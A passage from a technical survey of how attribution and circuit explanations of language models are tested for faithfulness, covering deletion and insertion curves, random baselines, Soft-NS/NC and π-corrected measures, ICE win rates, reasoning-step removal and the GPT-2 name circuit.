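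The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could fill that position, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it from the rest of the prompt. Suppose only three cities could fill the gap in "She moved to … in 2009": Lisbon with a probability of 0.2, Porto with 0.3 and Madrid with 0.5. If the response has a probability of 0.72 with Lisbon and practically zero with the others, the average is 0.144 and the score is log 5, or 1.61. If the rest of the prompt had made Lisbon nearly certain, the score would have been close to zero, even if the model had taken the response directly from that word. The formula has a term for every token in the vocabulary and requires the model's probabilities, which chatbots and commercial interfaces often don't provide.

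### How many runs it takes

The bakery prompt has three removable sentences if the question stays fixed, so there are eight possible versions. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.56 when only sentence 2 is left, and 0.008 whenever sentence 2 is missing. Removing sentence 2 first gives a deletion curve with an area of 0.127. The average area over all six removal orders is 0.324, which serves as the random baseline.

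Testing every combination of sentences soon becomes impractical, since 15 sentences have 32,768 combinations. Removing one sentence at a time needs only 15 runs, but it misses evidence that appears twice. For long inputs, grouping sentences reduces the number of runs. With twelve retrieved documents of 20 sentences each, removing one sentence at a time would take 240 runs. Removing one document at a time, and then one sentence at a time from the most important document, takes 32. This method also misses a fact that appears in two documents.

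ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a sparse linear formula to the results, so most sentences get a score of zero. For the bakery prompt, fitting a linear formula to the log-probabilities of all eight versions gives scores of −0.05, 4.35 and 0.18 for sentences 1, 2 and 3. A modest penalty on non-zero scores would reduce the scores of sentences 1 and 3 to zero. Pramanik and colleagues object that ContextCite needs many runs and works poorly when evidence is repeated or indirect, as expected of a formula that only adds up the effects of separate sentences.

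The number of runs matters most when each run costs money. Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME to sentences and capped it at 1,000 runs per prompt. Their prompts, which had about 15 sentences, always reached this limit. Their own method, ESCI, uses 20,000 runs to train a small network that predicts which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of the answer. ESCI needs no further runs after training, so it becomes cheaper than LIME after 20 prompts.

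### Following evidence through the generated text

A model often writes several sentences before its conclusion, and the conclusion may depend on them more than on the prompt. Suppose the model first writes "She lives in Lisbon" and then "So the bakery is in Lisbon". An attribution for the second sentence might give 0.7 to the first generated sentence, 0.2 to the question and 0.1 to sentence 3. Someone who looks only at the scores for the prompt would then see 0 for sentence 2.

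Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes that 0.7 back to the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores add up to one, and multiplies the scores along every path to the prompt. If "She lives in Lisbon" got 0.9 of its score from sentence 2 and 0.1 from sentence 1, sentence 2 receives 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and sentence 1 receives 0.07.

Walker and Ewetz tested five attribution methods with and without this step. Their deletion tests removed sentences from the prompt and measured the probability of the original output. The main comparison used 500 examples from each of two data sets: MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and Facts, where the output lists three of nine facts in the prompt. The five methods, two data sets, two models (the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3) and two measures (the deletion area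 and a variant that also depends on the sizes of the scores) gave 40 comparisons. CAGE scored better in all 40, as well as in 40 more with smaller models and 40 on arithmetic problems.

CAGE's improvements are consistent but vary greatly in size. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3, CAGE reduced one method's deletion area from 0.305 to 0.230. On Facts, it reduced another's from 0.185 to 0.184. The average improvement in the main comparison was 11%, and the choice of starting method often made a larger difference. On MorehopQA with Llama 3, integrated gradients scored 0.412 with CAGE, while context length probing, which removes sentences and measures the change in the model's predictions, scored 0.332 without it. The results include no random baseline.

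Results from Yuan and colleagues independently support tracing evidence through the generated text. When they removed that step from their method, VTRACE, its average insertion area for images and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

Walker and Ewetz also ran a test with a known answer. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems, then counted how many of the real sentences got between 0.5 and 1.5 times the score they would get if the total were split equally among the real sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

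However, this test has a serious flaw: an attribution can get perfect marks without distinguishing real sentences from unrelated ones. In the illustrated example, four real sentences alternate with three unrelated ones, and a fair share is anything from 0.125 to 0.375. An attribution that scored all seven sentences equally would give each 0.143, which is within that range. Some of CAGE's gains may therefore come from spreading the scores more evenly.

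### Several curves for one method

HETA multiplies two quantities. One estimates how much information flows from a token to the output through the model's attention layers. The other combines the effect of masking the token with the curvature of the output, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is zero. Pramanik and colleagues report five perturbation measures side by side for GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on texts with distracting sentences between related words. These are four of them:

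| Method | Most relevant first (higher is better) | Least relevant first (lower is better) | Gap between the curves (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GiLOT | 43.1 | 41.3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ReAGent | 42.6 | 41.9 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 42.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Attention rollout | 41.3 | 42.9 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

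All five measures rank the six methods identically, but this agreement is weak evidence because the paper's descriptions of the columns can't all be right. It describes the first column as the area under the probability curve, for which lower should be better, as in the study by Walker and Ewetz. The column probably shows the area above the curve. In that case, for the bottom three methods, removing the least relevant tokens first did more damage than removing the most relevant first, which would make these methods worse than a random order. Yet the gap between the curves is positive for all three.

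The margins are also small compared with those on Soft-NC, a measure that removes features only partially. On the same texts, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and no other method exceeded 2.05. The apparent size of HETA's advantage therefore depends heavily on the measure.

Yuan and colleagues tested HETA on questions about images, and it ranked between fourth and seventh of eight methods on insertion with images and text together. The comparison may disadvantage HETA because they explained entire responses, whereas HETA was designed to explain single tokens. Their own method ranked first, as HETA did in the paper that introduced it.

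### When only the text is available

A user of a commercial chatbot often sees no probabilities and has to compare texts. Rezaee and colleagues pick a sentence from the original answer, have the model write a new answer from an altered prompt, and score how well the new answer retains that sentence. Let F be this retention score. Then

generative sufficiency = F(answer from the selected sentences alone)

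generative comprehensiveness = F(answer from the remaining sentences)

Higher values are better for the first measure and lower values for the second, the reverse of the usual directions. The "faithfulness gap" is the first minus the second. It is the same quantity as the sum of scores that Hsia and colleagues inflated, except that it uses retention instead of probability.

They measured retention in three ways. A second model judged whether the new answer implies the old sentence; a similarity score compared the meanings of the sentences; and, where probabilities were available, they used the old sentence's log-probability. The task was to write a biography from a list of facts. These are the gaps for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters:

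| How the facts were selected | Implication | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own choice, when asked | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching looks for facts that share wording with the answer, without running the model. It beats ESCI by a wide margin on two of the three measures, which is plausible for a task that is largely copying facts. Rezaee and colleagues consider implication the best measure because it doesn't reward shared wording.

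But their implication score leaves out the judge's "neutral" verdict and compares only "implied" with "contradicted". If the judge rates a new answer 96% neutral, 3% implied and 1% contradicted, the score is 0.75, although the answer has almost no bearing on the sentence. Scores after removal can therefore stay high for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The random selections were deliberately sparse, and any short selection tends to have a negative gap because keeping one fact out of 15 preserves very little, while removing one preserves nearly everything. The random row is therefore a fair baseline only for selections of the same size.

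### Answers from memory and refusals

If a prompt contained the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, followed by a question about where it is, removing the statement would hardly change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider this one reason removal tests are unsuitable for large language models. They cite models that still predicted a sentiment after every word expressing it was removed, and models that answered questions without the necessary information in the prompt. Their opinion paper is about explanations that models write of their own outputs, but the objection applies to any attribution.

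They add that such a result can also be evidence against the explanation, because if the output stays the same without the highlighted words, those words weren't its true basis. This doesn't always follow, since memory can act as a backup, like the second word in the OR model ("dull" or "boring"). The model may have used "Paris" from the prompt and turned to memory only when the word was missing. Comprehensiveness is low whether the model originally used the prompt or memory. Sufficiency also becomes uninformative, because almost any selection that includes the question will preserve the answer.

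Refusals distort the test in the opposite direction. A model may decline to answer a prompt that looks broken, and the score then drops no matter which words the researcher removed. But a refusal can also be correct. If sentences 2 and 3 are missing, "The text doesn't say" is the right response to the bakery question, and it shows that the evidence mattered. Removing whole sentences instead of scattered tokens keeps the prompt readable and should make refusals of broken-looking prompts rarer. Scoring a fixed answer prevents the model from writing a refusal, but a model inclined to refuse will still give the first word, "It", a low probability. Scoring only "Lisbon", after "It is in", largely avoids this.

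The simplest protection against memory is to use content that the model can't have memorized. The Facts task does this fairly well, because a model that has memorized all nine facts still can't predict which three the output will list. Rezaee and colleagues told the model to use only the facts in the prompt. This helps less, because the biographies are of real people and a model may not follow the instruction. Pramanik and colleagues built a data set by placing an irrelevant story before a science passage and a question. One question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which most language models could answer without the passage.

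Where memory can't be ruled out, one can measure it. Rezaee and colleagues scale the log-probability L of the original sentence so that an empty prompt scores zero and the full prompt scores one:

retention = [L(altered prompt) − L(empty prompt)] / [L(full prompt) − L(empty prompt)]

They cut off values outside that range. For question answering, a prompt containing only the question would be a better zero point, because a model is unlikely to produce "Paris" without a question about the tower, even if it can answer that question. The scaling becomes unstable when the model can answer from the question alone. If L is −0.10 with the full prompt and −0.20 with only the question, a removal that lowers L to −0.15 gives a retention of 0.5, even though the answer's probability has only fallen from 0.90 to 0.86. Leaving such questions out of the test is safer.

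A test can also change the evidence instead of removing it. If the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the model answers "Rome", it is using the prompt. The altered prompt is also fluent, so the model is less likely to refuse to answer. In one of their tests, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible alternative before computing the perturbation curve. Averaged over four models, HETA scored 0.63, ReAGent 0.44 and attention rollout 0.24. A swap tests only whether the model follows the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training, and a model that answers "Paris" may have processed the sentence and treated it as false.

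Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single rewritten answer is poor evidence. Rezaee and colleagues averaged their text comparisons over three runs. Repeating the unaltered prompt as well would show how much of the original sentence disappears by chance.

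## Language-model comparisons at equal sparsity and against random words

With language models, as with molecules, an explanation can score well on a fidelity test just because it is long. Two studies control for length in different ways. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) make every attribution method keep the same expected share of the words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each explanation with random sets of the same number of words. In both studies, random words do as well as the attribution method's choice more often than one might expect.

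### Keeping words in proportion to their scores

Huang and Chan's work corrects an earlier pair of measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words alike. Two methods that both select "like" and "movie" but rank them differently get the same score, because the test deletes the same two words. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed a softer kind of removal to distinguish such methods.

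A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers. Soft removal randomly sets some of these numbers to zero, with a probability set by the token's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test (Soft-NS) and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test (Soft-NC). Zhao and Aletras hoped that partly erased tokens would disrupt a model less than missing ones. The measures also use every token's score, so nobody has to decide how many words belong to the explanation.

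Zhao and Aletras checked the measures on four data sets by pairing each real attribution with random scores for the same text. The real attribution scored better in 52.9% of pairs on Soft-NC and 46.2% on Soft-NS, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% on the ordinary versions. This is an improvement if real attributions are usually better than random ones, as they assume. But even on the best of the four measures, the real attribution scored better only slightly more than half the time. Either the measures are bad at identifying good attributions or many of the attributions were no better than random, and the experiment doesn't show which.

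Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the measures to text generation. They found that altering a prompt often removed nearly all the probability of the original next token, so the fall was about the same whichever words they altered. They therefore compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(the sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

P and Q are the two lists of next-token probabilities. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both. With all distances measured from the output for the full prompt,

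Soft-NS = [H(blank) − H(kept)]/H(blank), or zero if this is negative

Soft-NC = H(removed)/H(blank)

The "kept" prompt tends to retain high-scoring tokens, the "removed" prompt tends to lose them, and the "blank" prompt has every vector set to zero. Higher values are better for both measures.

Suppose the next token can only be "Lisbon" or "Oslo". The full prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the blank prompt gives 0.1 and 0.9, and keeping the high-scoring tokens gives 0.5 each. The distances from the full-prompt probabilities are 0.632 for the blank prompt and 0.325 when the high-scoring tokens are kept, which gives a Soft-NS of 0.49.

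The Hellinger distance ignores the direction of a change, so Soft-NC rises whether a removal makes the model more or less confident in "Lisbon". Soft-NC can also exceed 1, because a partly erased prompt can change the output more than a blank one.

### Why random scores came second

In these tests, the size of the scores determines how much of the text is kept. Huang and Chan ran the measures on IMDb film reviews with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, keeping or zeroing each token's entire vector. They included random scores and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a blank input.

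| Source of the scores | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of eight. They average about 0.5 and kept 80 words, which implies inputs of roughly 160 words. Value zeroing kept only 5% of those words. Soft-NS follows the number of words kept almost exactly, so here it depends very little on which words were kept.

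Dividing by a random baseline doesn't solve this. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each soft score by the score for random attributions, and Zhao and Shan report the logarithm of the same ratio. The ratio is fair only if the random scores keep as much text as the method's scores do. HETA's wide lead on Soft-NC is doubtful for the same reason, unless its scores and those of the methods it beat had similar averages.

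### The same expected number of words

Huang and Chan correct the measures by raising all of a method's scores to a power, α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Suppose four words have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The average is 0.25, so the test keeps one word on average. With α = ½ the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average is 0.45. The words stay in the same order. Another method needs a different α to reach 0.45, but both then keep 1.8 words on average. (A score of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive α, so a method that gives most words zero can't reach a high π.)

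The corrected measures are π-Soft-NS, where π is the share of words kept, and π-Soft-NC, where π is the share removed. Huang and Chan calculated both for π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaged 15 random draws at each value, and took the area under the curve. They used three classification data sets (IMDb, the film-review sentences of SST-2, and BoolQ) and two text-generation tasks, answering questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) and continuing biographies (WikiBio).

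On π-Soft-NS, every method beat random scores on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the methods scored between 0.459 and 0.505 and random scores 0.427. The averages for π-Soft-NC are less reassuring:

| Source of the scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
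| Gradient size | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Random numbers | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Value zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.502 | not tested |

Random scores match or beat three methods on each model, but not the same three.

BoolQ accounts for much of the first column, since Llama 3.1 8B gave scores between 1.56 and 2.40 on that data set and nearly all its other scores were below 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first place to fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT, and random scores beat only ReAGent. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines to get the best scores on these measures for each model and data set, but ran most of the other methods with default settings. Grad-ELLM's lead of 0.003 on Mistral is therefore weak evidence that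 it gives better explanations.

ReAGent's performance relative to random can depend heavily on the choice of measure. In Zhao and Shan's own tests on Soft-NC, its average log ratio to random (zero means no better than random) was 4.50 for TellMeWhy and 1.98 for WikiBio. In Huang and Chan's tests on π-Soft-NC, it did slightly worse than random on both data sets with both of the smaller models. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because Zhao and Shan used older models and Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to far fewer steps to save time.

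The advantage over random scores also depends on π. On SST-2 with Llama 3.1 8B, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS when π was between 0.5 and 0.65, and some beat them on π-Soft-NC from about 0.6. A short explanation requires a much smaller π. Huang and Chan suggest that at small π the model may need more context to do the task at all, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. A third possibility is that a text with most of its vectors set to zero is so unlike normal input that it hardly matters which words are left.

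Two further results suggest the attributions do carry information. When Huang and Chan fixed the model's attention weights at their original values, so it couldn't redirect attention away from the gaps, random scores beat only ReAGent on Llama 3.1 8B and only integrated gradients on Mistral. They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, in which every method removes or restores the same number of words at each step, and recorded how often the prediction flipped. On Llama, the random order had the worst average on both tests, though ReAGent was barely better.

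### Fifty random explanations of the same size

Basu and Chakraborty's framework, ICE, again uses whole words and a fixed explanation length. Its measure, normalised score retention, uses the same scaling as the retention formula of Rezaee and colleagues, but applies it to the model's score for its original prediction. Retention is one if the selected words alone preserve that score, and zero if they produce a score no higher than the instruction does with no text to classify.

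In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

Another pair of words might also have a retention of 0.79, so ICE draws 50 random sets of the same number of words and calculates the retention of each. The win rate is the share of these sets with a lower retention than the explanation. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" have a higher retention than 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92%.

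Ties count as losses, so purely random explanations would average slightly under 50%. Ties lower the win rate more for very short texts. Five words have only ten possible pairs, so a random draw will also pick "gorgeous" and "seductive" about one time in ten, and even a perfect explanation would have an expected win rate of about 90%.

ICE also gives each explanation a p-value, which is the chance of a result this good if the selected words were no better than random:

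p = (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well)/(50 + 1)

In the film example, a win rate of 92% gives a p of 5/51, or 0.098, which is just under the study's limit of 0.10 before any correction for testing many explanations. In a separate study of BERT, an older type of model, Basu and Chakraborty tested four attribution methods on five data sets, using 100 random sets. In 17 of the 20 combinations, no individual explanation was significantly better than random. A method can therefore beat random selection on average even when there is little evidence that any one of its explanations does.

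A fair random set must also come from the same part of the prompt as the explanation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran integrated gradients on 120 questions and found that the model's earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. If an explanation may include that earlier output, comparing it with random words from the question alone would be misleading. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the features that could have received a score and hold everything else fixed.

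### Replacing deletion with infill

The main experiment covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. Basu and Chakraborty tested them on 500 examples from each of four English data sets: SST-2, IMDb, e-SNLI and AG News, whose articles fall into four topics. They used attention and gradients to select the top 20% of tokens.

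They removed the other 80% either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaces each removed token with one from another example in the data set, after excluding words that point to a label. Infill keeps the length of the text, but the result is no more natural than with deletion. In the film example, infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which has a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

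These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and data set | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, IMDb | 44.0% | 38.3% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the same explanations go from much better than random to worse than random. Infill gave higher win rates for four of the seven models on IMDb, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves little text that the model can read normally.

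Basu and Chakraborty set their own thresholds, calling a win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near-random, and anything lower "anti-faithful". Changing the removal method moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold. Three results crossed 50% and six crossed 60%, so the removal method sometimes changes the verdict whichever of these three thresholds is used.

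The size of the problem depends on which removal methods one considers. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on SST-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with two kinds of mask token. Basu and Chakraborty left mask tokens out of the main experiment because the tokens made the outputs of such models degenerate. That choice is reasonable, but deletion and infill also produce text unlike the training data, and no independent standard determines how much difference is acceptable.

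Infilled words can also introduce new evidence. The list of excluded words blocked no words for AG News, so a replacement could point to another topic. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that this affects fewer than 0.2% of examples. A broader check of whole texts found such words in 3.7%, with no significant effect on the win rate.

They recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Shilpika and colleagues recommend only that researchers use identical alterations when comparing attribution methods. That makes rankings fairer, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI.

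### Explanations that do worse than random words

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, data set and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In several examples from Llama 3.1, gradients gave the highest score to "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous", and the explanations beat none of the random sets.

However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. The confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for selected results extend up to 5.5 percentage points on either side, so some of these nine may be no worse than random. The clearest failure was GPT-2 with gradients on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 29.5%. GPT-2 chose the right label for about 31% of those examples, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels, so it had hardly any skill for an explanation to capture.

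GPT-2's win rate for attention on SST-2 also depended on the wording of the instruction, ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings. On German texts, its win rate for attention rose with the length of the explanation, from 47.2% with the top 10% of tokens to 66.6% with the top half. Comparing explanations with random sets of equal size removes the advantage of long explanations, but the win rate still depends on the size chosen.

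Length may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. On SST-2, gradients did worse than random in five of Basu and Chakraborty's seven models, including Mistral. In Huang and Chan's study, gradients clearly beat random scores on π-Soft-NS for Mistral on the same data set (0.443 against 0.317). Basu and Chakraborty kept only 20% of the tokens, whereas Huang and Chan averaged over shares from 5% to 95%, and on SST-2 the Llama curves show an advantage mainly when more than half of the words remain. Explanations that keep 20% of the tokens can still beat random words, as attention did for Qwen on IMDb with a win rate of 94.9%, but they may not be short, since 20% of a long film review can be 100 tokens.

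Neither study shows how the models respond to natural text. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed vectors may differ from anything in ordinary writing. Madsen and colleagues require that training prepare the model for the alterations, and by that standard none of these tests would establish faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty wanted to test models as people use them, so F-Fidelity's remedy of fine-tuning the model on incomplete inputs didn't suit their study.

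### The comparison with ERASER

Basu and Chakraborty also compared their verdicts with those of the ERASER benchmark's measures in 120 settings (ten larger models, six reasoning tasks and two measures). Here they removed steps from the models' written reasoning instead of words from the input. They set the passing mark at 0.5 for the ERASER score and 55% for the win rate.

The two approaches disagreed in 53 settings (44%). In 49 of these, the explanation passed on the ERASER score but not on the win rate. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the selected steps beat random steps only 19% of the time. Removing almost any steps did a lot of damage, so the high score was no evidence that the explanation had found the important ones.

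The 44% figure depends on both pass marks. DeYoung and colleagues didn't set a pass mark for ERASER, and they published random baselines alongside their scores. A reader who compared the scores with the baselines would have caught many of the same failures. The three agreements that Basu and Chakraborty list as examples include win rates of 51%, 53% and 56%, close enough to the pass mark that a small change would reverse some of the verdicts. The Llama example is more convincing than the overall percentage because a win rate of 19% would fail under any sensible pass mark.

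### Larger models

Most of these results come from open models with at most eight billion parameters. The main exception is Huang and Chan's test on Llama 3.1 70B, where random scores still beat three of the seven methods on π-Soft-NC. They compressed the model to fit it on one processor, which may have changed its behaviour slightly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies removal and keep-only tests to models as large as Qwen 2.5 32B, replacing tokens with zero vectors. Basu and Chakraborty hadn't validated their word-level test above 70 billion parameters, where 50 random sets per explanation take a lot of computation.

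Users of commercial models can't read the attention weights or gradients, or set a token's vector to zero. One way around this is to explain an open model that behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared eleven models on BoolQ and found that the predictions of Llama 3.3 70B matched those of GPT-4o fairly well, with a squared correlation of 0.852. Qwen's half-billion-parameter model matched none of the others well, including larger Qwen models, which is a reason not to generalise from very small models. Even a close match in predictions doesn't guarantee that two models rely on the same sentences.

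Removing sentences from a model's written reasoning requires only the ability to send the model text. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including some of the leading ones from early 2026. They removed one reasoning sentence at a time to see whether the answer changed, then gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to produce the same answer. On SST-2, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88.3% of the time, and a single sentence was enough 1.6% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.1% and 98.2%.

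Basu and Chakraborty describe GPT-5.4's reasoning on this task as decorative, but the results are also consistent with redundant reasoning. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that each identified the slowness or the tone as negative. Any one of them was enough, so removing one did not change the answer, just as deleting "dull" makes no difference when "boring" is still there.

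Their own results show that reasoning steps can matter as a group even when no single step does. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of a set of arithmetic problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, yet removing a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Removing progressively larger random groups of sentences would show how much of the reasoning the model can lose before its answer changes.

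## Removal tests on components inside language models

Researchers can also run removal tests on parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt, such as attention heads (which copy information between token positions), the connections between such units, or the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output) as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. People usually find these patterns, the features, easier to interpret than single neurons.

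A circuit is a small set of a model's parts said to perform a task. Its fidelity, which writers on circuits call faithfulness, is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers replace the output of every other part. Its sparsity is the share of the model's parts left out of the circuit.

### Calculating a circuit's faithfulness

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the formula

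faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)]/[m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is average performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. ICE's normalised score retention scales scores for words in the same way.

Suppose the prompt is "The parents", and m is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Suppose also that m is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every part replaced and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. If the circuit has 20 of the model's 1,000 parts, its sparsity is 0.98. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that favour "is", just as leaving "overlong" out of the film review raised the probability of "positive".

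To test completeness, Marks and colleagues replace the circuit, keep everything else, and apply the same formula. The ideal score is now zero. If the preference for "are" only falls to 1.9, the score is 0.4, so the other 980 parts can do 40% of the task without the circuit.

Marks and colleagues tested verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. Fewer than 100 learned features accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. However, an autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and the circuits could include what it missed as a single part, even though this error consists of many numbers. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The circuit they later interpreted by hand had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

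### The GPT-2 name circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit, found in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They disabled the others by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice.

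The full model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. With only the circuit intact, the margin was 0.46 smaller, so faithfulness was 87%. (They didn't subtract the score of an empty circuit.)

Their test of completeness was stricter than the later one. It required the circuit and the full model to behave alike no matter which heads were removed from both. The gap between them stayed small when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups with the same function. When they searched for the heads whose removal would widen the gap most, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.

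To test minimality, they checked whether each head made a difference in at least one situation. Every head did, but some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original size.

Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the main gap in the explanation. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. The two groups of heads are redundant, like "dull" and "boring" in the OR model. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for the general problem that two circuits can both be faithful while sharing few connections.

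Removing heads one at a time tends to miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by their effect when other heads are also disabled. It ranked a backup head above a non-backup head with a probability of 0.941 to 0.974, depending on the replacement method, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for removing single heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) supplements faithfulness with a measure called "kill", the damage done by removing the circuit as a share of the damage done by replacing every part. In the invented example above, kill would be 0.6.

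### The same circuit under other replacement methods

The 87% figure depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues disabled the other heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with different combinations of three changes: replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages, replacing single connections instead of whole heads, and ignoring the token positions at which each head was supposed to act. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of such choices.

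Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's margin, which the score is divided by, was close to zero on those prompts.

In another of their tests, accuracy depends on what replaces the model's activations. Pythia-2.8B has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With every activation replaced by its average, it is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is never right, because those activations contain evidence for a wrong answer.

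Miller and colleagues also used a tiny model compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that connection's values with those from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros destroys the position information. The correct circuit therefore includes the connection only when the test uses zeros. Earlier researchers had searched using values from another prompt but compared their results with the circuit for zeros, so their search methods seemed to fail. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same kind of replacement.

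### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

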